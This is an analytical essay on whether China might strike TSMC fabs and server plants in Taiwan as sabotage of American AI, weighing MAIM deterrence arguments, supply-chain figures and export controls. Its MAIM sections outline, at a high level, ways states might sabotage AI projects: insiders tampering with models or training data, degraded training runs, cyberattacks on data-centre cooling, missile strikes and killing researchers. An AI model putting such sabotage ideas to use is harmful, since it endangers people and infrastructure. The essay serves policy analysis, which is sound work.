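# Taiwan's chip fabs and AI server plants as targets for sabotaging a rival's AI

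## Where AI chips and servers are made, and the dispute over Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the southeast coast of China. Factories there make most of the chips that train and run the leading AI models, and Taiwanese companies assemble many of the servers that hold them. American firms design most of these chips and own many of the data centres that use them. The People's Republic of China claims the island as Chinese territory but has never ruled it. Some analysts conclude that if Beijing came to fear a decisive American lead in AI, its easiest way to stop that lead might be to wreck factories in Taiwan rather than attack targets on American soil.

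If China hit a chip factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with a missile, it could say that its target was American AI. It is an open question whether the strike would leave China better off, and whether anyone in Taipei or Washington would accept it as sabotage of American technology rather than an attack on Taiwan. Beijing could borrow some vocabulary from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which a state bidding for AI dominance expects its rivals to sabotage its project. "Broken nest" proposals would deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy the same factories. Much depends on which chip and server plants are in Taiwan and which are elsewhere, and that balance is shifting.

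### From a design in California to a rack in Texas

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs AI chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. Nvidia owns no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a contract manufacturer with headquarters in Hsinchu, in northern Taiwan. AMD also uses TSMC, as does Google for its own AI processors.

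Inside the fab, machines build the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print with it (Kumar, 2026, *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*). The industry names each generation of process after a length in nanometres (nm). The length no longer measures anything in particular, but a smaller number means a newer process with denser circuits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4 nm-class process. Their successors, the Rubin chips, use a 3 nm process, which TSMC will not run in the United States before 2027.

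A processor needs a large store of very fast memory right beside it to do much AI work. That memory comes mostly from South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung make it by stacking memory chips. Micron, an American firm, also supplies some. Advanced packaging joins the finished processor and the memory into one AI chip, typically by mounting them side by side on a thin layer that connects them. TSMC does this in its own plants in Taiwan, at sites that include Zhunan, Taichung and Tainan, and other Taiwanese firms such as ASE do part of the work.

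Packaging is no longer the cheap, routine part of chipmaking it once was. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) gives a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, on which C.C. Wei, the company's chairman and chief executive, described packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC already makes these in volume, and Wei thought no other company could. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the behaviour of customers, who have kept sending packaging work to Taiwan even when an American fab made the silicon.

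After testing, the chips go to a server plant. The main manufacturers are Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wistron's affiliate Wiwynn, all Taiwanese. Their workers mount the chips on boards and add ordinary processors, network equipment, power supplies and cooling. For the largest systems, they then fit the boards into a rack, a cabinet that can hold 72 GPUs and weigh more than a tonne. Many companies do the board work in one country and the rack work in another. For example, a GPU designed by Nvidia might be made in Tainan, combined with Korean memory at another Taiwanese plant, mounted on a board in Hsinchu or Taoyuan, and fitted into a rack in Mexico or Texas before going by lorry to an American data centre.

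### How much of the work happens on the island

The most commonly quoted figure is that TSMC makes over 90 percent of the world's most cutting-edge chips, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). Kumar gives the same share for "advanced" chips and adds that most of TSMC's manufacturing takes place in Taiwan. Both figures cover the whole company, including its plants outside Taiwan, so they don't measure how much production a missile strike on the island could hit.

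TSMC's revenue by process gives a closer estimate of Taiwan's share. According to the company's October call, 3 nm chips brought in 33 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and 2 nm chips another 8 percent. At the time, TSMC made both in volume only in Taiwan, with 3 nm production in Tainan and 2 nm production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, so all of that 41 percent came from the island. The 5 nm family, which includes the 4 nm processes, brought in a further 28 percent, some of it from Arizona.

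Other companies, including Samsung and Intel, can make advanced chips, but *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) describes TSMC as the only company producing at the scale and precision that frontier AI requires. TSMC also has no spare capacity to replace lost production. Wei told analysts in October that demand still far exceeded what the company could supply.

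Advanced packaging is probably at least as concentrated in Taiwan as fabrication is. The best evidence is reports that even chips from TSMC's American fab must return to Taiwan for packaging before they reach customers. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in August 2025 that this would be necessary until Arizona had its own packaging, and Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* described the same return trip, for packaging and testing, in January 2026. A fire or missile strike at a key packaging plant in Taiwan could therefore delay chips made in both Taiwan and the United States.

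"Taiwan's share" of server production can mean the servers assembled on the island or those assembled by Taiwanese companies anywhere, which is a much larger number. Foxconn builds AI servers in Guadalajara and Houston as well as in Taiwan. Wistron and Wiwynn have plants in Ciudad Juárez, across the border from Texas, and Wistron has chosen Fort Worth for another. Quanta has long assembled servers in California and Tennessee. Market shares by company count all of this as Taiwanese, so they are a poor guide to how much production would survive a strike on Taiwan. The island's own share of finished AI servers is uncertain, but it has very likely been falling as final assembly moves closer to American customers.

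Server assembly is easier to move than chipmaking, and investment figures give a rough sense of the difference. Wang (2026) reports in *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion* that eight Taiwanese electronics manufacturers had disclosed about $2.9 billion of factory purchases and investment plans in Texas since January 2024, nearly half of what they had committed to factory sites across the United States. Their US total is therefore around $6 billion, while TSMC's plan for one site in Texas costs nearly four times as much. But a server plant in Houston still needs chips, and usually boards and other parts, that start out in Taiwan.

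### Arizona, Texas and the building boom at home

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, has made 4 nm-class chips in volume since late 2024. Its yields, the share of chips that work, are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The fab has also made Nvidia GPUs, and it remains the only one of TSMC's Arizona fabs in production.

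TSMC's second Arizona fab shows how long it can take to get from a finished building to volume production. TSMC finished the structure in 2025. According to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), equipment was to start moving in during the last quarter of 2026, and volume production of 3 nm chips should follow in the third quarter of 2027. Before volume production begins, engineers have to get the line to produce good chips consistently, and each customer has to test its own designs on it.

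Most AI chips made in Arizona almost certainly still go back to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, and its December announcement gave no date for the plant and no list of the chips it will handle. *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand advanced packaging in the state. That agreement was signed in June, and the second route it would provide was still in preparation in December. Until one of these plants is running, the American fab makes the supply chain longer but leaves it dependent on Taiwan.

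TSMC plans to build far more in Arizona than it has so far. It has committed $265 billion to the state, more than four years of its total capital spending at the 2026 rate. The latest $100 billion came in July 2026, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits it to a trade and investment deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January of that year. The money is to pay for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026. At the ceremony, President Trump put the investment at $365 billion, a figure the company later corrected.

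In October 2026 Wei confirmed that TSMC had sent teams to Texas to evaluate sites. He was also discussing a role for TSMC in Terafab, the chip complex that Elon Musk plans to build in the state, on the condition that TSMC ran any plant it was involved in, but Musk had written that his own side would build and run the fab. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports that by late November TSMC had filed plans for a separate $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, where production would start in 2031.

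Suppliers may follow TSMC and Foxconn to the United States. Taiwan is raising at least $4 billion, through its electrical and electronics manufacturers' association, for an industrial park in Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas*. The park is for the many small manufacturers on which TSMC and Foxconn rely, so it would serve both chipmaking and server assembly. It may matter as much as a new fab, since a fab built abroad still depends on Taiwan if its chemicals, parts and repair crews are all there.

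TSMC is building faster in Taiwan than abroad. Wei said in October that nearly 20 plants were under construction. Over the next few years, the company plans to build 13 fabs and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas, so roughly seven in ten of the new plants would be in Taiwan. A senior TSMC executive said in a September speech that the pace is four to five times the company's historical norm, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026).

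The table shows the status of the main advanced fabs as of December 2026. The dates come from TSMC, and for fabs not yet in production they are target dates.

| Location | Process | State |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | In volume production since late 2025; capacity still growing |
| Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm | In volume production; one more fab due in the first half of 2027, another in the first half of 2028 |
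| Phoenix, first fab | 4 nm class | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Phoenix, second fab | 3 nm | Building complete; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Phoenix, third fab | 2 nm and a newer process, A16 | Equipment due from September 2027; production by the end of the decade |
| Phoenix, fifth fab | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December 2026; no production date |
| Japan, second fab | 3 nm | Production due in 2028 |
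| Brazos County, Texas | 2 nm or newer | Proposed; production from 2031 |

According to the City of Phoenix, about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona, up from none, once the company has completed all the fabs it has announced there. Nobody has set a date for this, but it would be in the 2030s. Nearly all of the remaining 70 percent or so would presumably be in Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought it unlikely that the United States would gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Schedules have sped up a little since then, but not enough to change that judgement.

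### The claim, the ambiguity and the export controls

China's claim to Taiwan goes back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the Communists won the mainland, and the defeated government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan, which it still governs, as a democracy since the 1990s. Beijing holds that the island is a province of China and must one day be "reunified" with it. It prefers to achieve this by pressure and persuasion but has never ruled out force, and a 2005 law authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or peaceful reunification becomes impossible. Taiwan's public has meanwhile grown less willing to unify. According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027. That order is not a decision to invade, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to weigh more in any such decision than chips or AI.

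The United States does not say whether it would fight for Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. In 1979 it moved diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing, and Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for the sale of defensive weapons to the island but contains no promise to send troops. The policy is meant to make Beijing reckon with a possible American intervention without letting Taipei count on one, so that Taipei has reason not to provoke a war by declaring independence. President Biden said several times that American forces would defend the island, but each time officials said the policy had not changed. The policy works only if American intervention looks plausible, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report growing doubt about that, which they attribute to political dysfunction in Washington and a public tired of foreign wars.

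American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. The Biden administration introduced the main controls starting in October 2022, with the stated aim of denying China the computing power to train and run frontier AI models. They also bind TSMC, because its fabs depend on American technology, so a Chinese AI company cannot order the best chips from Hsinchu. The Trump administration has since loosened the rules on chips. In January 2026 it was moving to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a strong processor from the generation before Blackwell, over the loud objections of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Even then, China was to get older chips while American firms bought the newest, and the limits on chipmaking machines have held back Chinese efforts to make up the difference at home.

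### The silicon shield

For years, many people in Taiwan and abroad believed that the island's chip industry made it safer because the world, China included, needs its chips. This idea is known as the "silicon shield". China's factories put Taiwanese chips into phones, computers and cars. A war would cut off the supply and might leave the fabs unusable for a long time, so Beijing has a reason to avoid one.

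Another version of the claim is that if the American economy cannot do without Taiwan's fabs, the United States has to defend them whatever its official policy says. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, strongly objects to this version. He argues that protecting TSMC's plants cannot justify a war with a nuclear-armed China, and he suspects that the investment in Arizona may come to look like a bribe to keep the Americans committed. The Arizona plants could equally weaken the case for fighting, since each working fab there reduces the American need for fabs in Taiwan. Goldstein accepts that they should have this effect in theory.

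Export controls weaken the shield on the Chinese side, because China has less reason to spare factories that supply its rival and may not sell it their best products. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue on these grounds that the fabs could become a target if Chinese leaders came to believe that they were falling irrevocably behind in AI. Stratechery accepts that danger and therefore proposes selling Nvidia's chips to China and letting Huawei and other Chinese companies buy from TSMC directly, so that Beijing keeps a stake in the fabs. Amodei has compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

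It is hard to know how strong the shield ever was, because the prospect of war with the United States and a difficult sea crossing may also have deterred China from invading. The controls have not entirely removed China's stake. They target AI chips and the most advanced computing, and Chinese firms have continued to buy other Taiwanese chips, including 3 nm phone processors made in the same Tainan fabs.

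## What counts as sabotaging a rival's AI

If Beijing described a strike on a Taiwanese fab as sabotage of American AI, it would be relying on MAIM, an idea that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed in March 2025. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Much of the later debate also covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work.

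### The argument for MAIM

A government might want to stop a rival from building superintelligence because the rival could use it to dominate or disarm everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger every country, including the one that built it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that the major powers already had the means to stop such a project, because the most ambitious ones need huge numbers of chips in data centres that a state can't easily hide or defend. If states expect a bid for dominance to be sabotaged, they have a reason not to make one.

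The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side strikes first because the other could still strike back. But a nuclear power threatens to punish an attack, and it can do that by hitting any of many targets, as long as the harm is great enough. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a particular project, so the choice of target matters much more, because an attack that hurt the rival badly but left the project running would fail.

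*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reduces the argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. The premises are that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, that it therefore attacks American AI and delays it by at least six months, and that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts their probabilities at about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the ones before it, so the probability of all three is roughly 25 percent. These estimates are one analyst's judgement, but even this fairly sympathetic reader thinks MAIM is more likely to fail than to hold.

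A state sabotaging a rival's AI would escalate only as far as it had to. It would begin with espionage, to learn what the rival was building and where. The next step is covert sabotage. Planted or blackmailed insiders might tamper with the model or its training data, and hackers might degrade the training so that the finished system performs poorly. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while their operators looked for ordinary faults. If covert methods fell short, the state could turn to overt cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or on a nearby power plant. The next level is kinetic strikes on data centres, using weapons such as missiles or drones. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought these were probably unnecessary. The highest level is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

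### Where chip factories come in

Chip factories appear on this ladder once, under covert sabotage, where insiders might tamper with "AI chip fabrication facilities". For open attacks, the paper names only data centres and power plants. Its summary uses a looser phrase, "physical damage that disables AI infrastructure", which a Chinese spokesman could argue covers a fab. The paper discusses Taiwan mainly as a weak point in America's chip supply, and proposes making more chips in the United States to fix it. The ladder has no rung for attacks on a supplier outside the United States and China, let alone one on territory that the attacker claims as its own.

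Tampering with a fab's output also differs from destroying the fab. An insider who altered chips for one American customer would not affect the chips made for everyone else's phones and cars, while a missile would disrupt every customer's orders. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not develop this point, but *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national AI project built with today's supply chains could end up with Chinese "trojan horses" inside its data centres, including in chips from Taiwan.

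Delaney's list of possible attacks leaves out chip factories. It starts with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, then moves to deniable physical sabotage, such as hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. Next come frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes on data centres and the grid, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and finally high-altitude nuclear explosions to wreck electronics across the United States. Delaney mentions Taiwan only in an aside, saying that attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over the island. A strike on the fabs would presumably reverse that order, with AI sabotage leading to a war over Taiwan.

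Other writers draw the boundary more widely. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario much like MAIM. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that regards human extinction as the default result of building superintelligence. In their scenario, states slow one another down with "substantial actions to interfere with AI development", which could include destroying a rival's chip supply chain. They also want research on how long a country would need, from different starting points, to start making AI chips at home or to build a data centre. Those estimates would also help an attacker choose between a fab and a data centre. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high, and they favour an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development instead.

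In August 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*. According to headlines soon afterwards, he had urged the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centres, but some readers replied online that the report contained no such proposal. Its summary, introduction and recommendations don't mention military strikes or Taiwan. The closest they come is a recommendation to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

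Stokes goes further in passages quoted by the press. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. These quotations are probably genuine, since they fit the recommended exercise. In them, Stokes wants Washington to think strikes through in advance, but he does not call for strikes. The targets he names are the rival's own AGI systems and data centres, and neither the summary nor the quotations treat a chip factory, or anything in Taiwan, as a target.

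### Three tests and four targets

AI sabotage is deliberate damage meant to slow or stop a rival state's AI development. This definition depends on intent, and any attacker can claim a benign one. Some defenders of MAIM would widen the definition. Commenting on an essay critical of MAIM, someone who had evidently worked on the original paper argued that even stealing a model could count as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the United States and China. By that logic, nearly anything that set the United States back further than China would qualify, including a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip industry.

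The examples in the MAIM literature suggest a narrower definition, under which sabotage should hit a target that belongs to the rival's project, harm mainly that project, and do no more damage than it takes to stop it. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM would want data centres in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation. This relies on something like the narrower definition, because it makes sense only if the saboteur means to spare bystanders.

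| Target | Does it belong to the project? | Does the harm fall mainly on the project? | Is the damage limited to what stops it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American data centre training a frontier model | Yes | Yes, if it has few other users | It can be, for example if the attacker disables only the cooling |
| American power plant | Only if it exists to serve the data centre | Not if it feeds the public grid | Rarely, unless the attacker can cut off the data centre alone |
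| TSMC fab in Taiwan | No | No | No |
| Server plant in Taiwan filling one American order | The order does; the factory does not | Mostly | It can be, if the attacker damages only that order |

An attack on a data centre most clearly counts as sabotaging a rival's AI when one AI company has the whole site to itself. Many data centres rent computing power to thousands of businesses, including the Amazon data centres in the Gulf that Iran struck in March 2026. Similarly, some AI sites have their own gas turbines, and shutting those down is much the same as shutting down the data centre. But a power plant on the public grid also supplies homes and hospitals, so an attack on it is hard to present as an attack on AI alone.

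The fab fails all three tests. TSMC owns it, and because the Tainan fabs also make phone processors, a missile can't hit only the wafers meant for one American AI lab. Even if the building made only AI chips, they would go to several competing American companies and to buyers elsewhere. If one lab's project had alarmed Beijing, most of the harm would fall on organisations not involved in it.

An attack on a server plant comes closer to sabotaging a rival's AI. If a factory in Taoyuan, near Taipei, is assembling racks for a single American lab, the lab may already own some of the chips there, and losing them would affect few other customers. But the building and most of its workers are Taiwanese. The attack would also achieve less than one on a chip fab, because server assembly is much easier to move abroad. This probably makes server plants less worthwhile targets than fabs, even though attacking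 them looks more like AI sabotage.

Attacking a supplier in a third country has a precedent. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain broke into the Vemork works in Norway and blew up the equipment that made heavy water, which German scientists wanted for their nuclear research. They killed nobody. That November American bombers attacked the same works and a nearby fertiliser plant, killing about twenty Norwegian civilians, and Norway's government in exile protested. The commando raid meets at least the tests of limited harm and limited damage, but the bombing does not. Neither raid could start a war, because the Allies were already fighting Germany, which was occupying Norway, whereas a Chinese strike on Taiwan in peacetime could well start one.

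### A fab supplies the next project

A fab also fits badly because destroying it would come too late to stop a training run already under way. Suppose Chinese intelligence learned that an American lab had begun training a system that could give the United States a decisive lead. The chips training that system would have left the fab months earlier. An advanced wafer takes about three months or more to produce, and packaging, server assembly and installation add to that. Destroying the fab would leave those chips running and deprive the lab, and all its competitors, of chips they had hoped to install next year.

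This is a problem for MAIM's defenders, because the red line they propose leaves little time. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. The United States could move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. The commenter who defended the original paper replied that rivals could recognise at least one step, when thousands of AI systems begin doing AI research without human help and each generation speeds up work on the next. The commenter thought this process would probably take months, giving rivals time to notice it and interfere. That may be right, but a saboteur with only months would need to hit the data centre, because a lab that already had enough chips could finish before the loss of a fab affected it.

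The fab would matter more if the process took years. Automated research needs a great deal of compute, and a lab that couldn't add chips would eventually fall behind its plans. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. Near the upper end of that range, cutting off the supply of new chips might slow the American effort considerably, though it would still be a slow way to stop a particular project.

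An attacker who wanted to use the fabs would therefore have to strike early. CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. A strike on the fabs would have the most effect in the first phase, before the chips had reached any data centre. But that is also when Beijing would know least about whether an American breakthrough was coming, and CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable. China would be acting on a forecast, which looks much more like preventive war on an industry than sabotage of a project.

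There is still a serious argument for putting fabs on the ladder. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that strikes on data centres would work for long, because owners can rebuild and move training elsewhere in the meantime. Developers might also spread training across many sites or put data centres underground. All of this takes chips, and a country cut off from its main supplier would have trouble replacing the ones it lost. As data centres become harder to destroy, an attacker has more reason to target the factories that supply them, which remain concentrated in a few places.

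Barnett and Scher also see a dependence on concentrated hardware. They think the potential for sabotage is probably high while frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. If it did, fabs might for a while be the easiest part of the system to hit. That makes them useful targets in a long conflict but brings them no closer to passing the three tests. A campaign against both the data centres and the fabs would clearly not be a limited operation, because it would involve attacks on American soil as well as on Taiwan.

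### What the objections to MAIM mean for suppliers

One of the main objections to MAIM is that a threat to attack American data centres may not be credible, and this makes Taiwan a more tempting target. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would dare to hit a data centre in the United States. They note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike to be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Distance makes a missile strike riskier, because China's longest-range missiles carry nuclear warheads and Americans who saw one coming could not assume it was conventional. Taiwan, however, is within easy reach of conventional missiles. The danger of hitting America directly would strengthen the motive for targeting Taiwan that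 Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see in Chinese fears of falling behind.

But striking a supplier also makes the threat harder to understand. In response to the complaint about unclear red lines, Delaney notes that ambiguity can deter too. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, so it is more careful. An attacker can also show its limits by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, leaving time for talks before doing anything worse.

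This works reasonably well when the target is a training run, because the Americans can tell what the attacker objects to. If a missile hit Tainan, they would have to work out whether Beijing wanted a lab in California to stop training a model or had begun the war over Taiwan that it has threatened for decades. China could explain its aim, but that would help only if Washington believed the explanation, probably within hours. Taipei would have little reason to care about the explanation while Taiwan was under missile attack.

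Wildeford and Delaney, who drew some of their points from a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, also stress how far MAIM departs from present norms. Governments now treat training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. For MAIM to hold, they would have to come to see a large training run as something close to an act of war. Delaney replies that strategic thinking can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. But an attack on a supplier would be harder to justify, because Beijing would need other governments to accept both that a training run can justify an attack and that making chips for whoever might train the next model can too.

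MAIM depends on a bargain in which the leading state slows its project and the rival refrains from attacking. If China threatened an American data centre, the government deciding whether to slow down would also be the one that suffered if it decided wrongly. If China threatened a fab in Tainan, Washington would still control the AI projects, but the missiles would hit Taiwan. TSMC could stop making AI chips, but it has no say in what American labs do with the ones they already own. American leaders might give way to protect Taiwan, or they might decide to accept the island's losses. Either way, the threat would put less direct pressure on the people running the project than a threat to the project itself.

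Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to accept a slowdown if China agreed to limit its own AI too. If China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, it would probably provoke escalation. Mutual limits would be especially hard to achieve after a strike on the fabs. A lab can restart a paused training run soon after a deal, but a deal would not restore a destroyed fab, and China's own chipmakers would keep producing in the meantime. American leaders would have good reason to suspect that Beijing was trying to win the race, not just slow it down.

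## The argument that China would gain from destroying the fabs

A strike on the fabs might leave China better off in AI even if nobody accepted it as sabotage. Ben Thompson, who has lived in Taipei on and off for over two decades, warned in February 2025 that China could come to believe this. He was addressing the American government in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, an article in his newsletter Stratechery, and he repeated the warning more bluntly in January 2026. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who work at research centres in Washington, gave a similar warning in August 2025.

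### Six premises

None of these writers numbered their steps, but together their articles yield an argument with six premises:

1. Advanced AI could give the United States a decisive advantage over China, and Chinese leaders believe this.
2. American AI depends on chips made in Taiwan.
3. Export controls have left China less dependent on Taiwan's fabs than the United States is.
4. China can destroy the fabs with missiles, without invading the island.
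5. A strike will do less damage to American AI as TSMC opens plants abroad, so China loses something by waiting.
6. China would gain more from slowing American AI than the strike would cost it.

The claims about dependence have the best support. Thompson calls the American AI economy completely dependent on TSMC, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say America has a narrow lead in AI models, mostly because of better chips from Taiwan. Thompson dates China's shift away from Taiwan to 2018, when Washington acted against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. He predicted then that China would invest heavily in its own chips. When the first Trump administration barred Huawei from TSMC in 2020, he warned that cutting China off would make TSMC less of a deterrent. By 2025 SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, was producing Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a 7 nm process. These chips are well behind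 Nvidia's, but Thompson thought China could partly compensate by using faster memory and building more data centres with more power.

The writers differ on what China would do. Thompson wrote in Stratechery in January 2026 that Chinese missiles could easily destroy the fabs "even without an invasion". He argued that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would become "taking TSMC off of the board". Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write mainly about military action to take Taiwan, which would achieve both unification and a more even contest in AI. They insist that unification would matter more. Their article therefore gives little support to the idea of a missile strike alone, which would make the AI contest more even without achieving unification.

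They also give different reasons for urgency. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point to the plants in Arizona, which will eventually make Taiwan's fabs less vital to American AI. Thompson thinks that China normally does well to wait, because its military and industrial advantages grow every year, but that the prospect of American AI with real military uses would make it prudent to move sooner. His 2026 version of this argument is weaker, because China would strike only once the United States alone had such AI, when the chips running it were already installed. In his 2025 version, China acts on the prospect of such AI, which at least leaves time for a chip shortage to matter.

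Thompson also makes an older argument that has little to do with AI. China is expanding production of the simpler chips used in cars and refrigerators, while the United States still relies on Taiwan for many of them. He thinks this adds to China's motive for hitting TSMC, because losing that supply would hurt the whole American economy. A strike with that purpose would be even harder to pass off as AI sabotage.

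Neither article calculates whether the gain would outweigh the harm to China. Suppose Beijing put the chance of a decisive American lead at 10 percent and thought destroying the fabs would halve that chance. The strike would reduce the risk by five percentage points, so it would be worthwhile only if such a lead were at least 20 times as bad for China as the expected harm from the strike, including the risk of war with the United States. If Beijing put the initial chance at 50 percent, the lead would have to be at least four times as bad. These numbers are invented, but the less likely Beijing thought an American lead was, the worse that lead would have to be to justify the strike.

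### Do Chinese leaders expect a decisive American lead?

Official Chinese policy has mostly focused on using AI, with little sign of a rush to AGI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping led the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that he called for self-reliance and a strong orientation towards applications. The 140-page five-year plan of March 2026 mentions what may be AGI in less than half a sentence. Readers commenting on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* disagreed about whether the Chinese phrase meant AGI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, also found officials focused on spreading AI through the domestic economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

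A government could favour applications because it doubts that AGI is coming, or because it lacks the chips to pursue AGI at full speed. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI companies to both Beijing's policy and constraints on the industry. Those constraints make the focus on applications weaker evidence of what the leadership believes, because a government short of chips might talk about robots and factories while still worrying a good deal about American data centres.

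Some analysts think that Beijing already takes AGI very seriously. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes how the state builds computing centres and funds research while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. AI executives also have access to the leadership. According to a newsletter reposted on Personal Learnings, Premier Li Qiang invited Yan Junjie of the AI company MiniMax to a meeting in early 2026, weeks after the company's stock market listing. But Wu may have been trying to impress investors, and Li's invitation doesn't show that he shares Yan's views.

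Signs of concern grew stronger during 2026. In June, Chow reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) that Chinese developers were trying to catch up on AI that improves itself, after Anthropic said its Mythos model was edging closer to doing so. In July, Xi told scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China, in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), took as a sharper warning than his earlier ones. Later that month, he mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was his first known reference to that danger for AI specifically, though it remained unclear whether China's leaders worried about AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

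In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflicted with human expectations and threatened human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports this warning and describes the ambitions of Chinese labs such as Zhipu, which wants its next model to train itself fully. The author has the impression that Chinese AI companies are coming to believe in AGI but do not yet take superintelligence as seriously.

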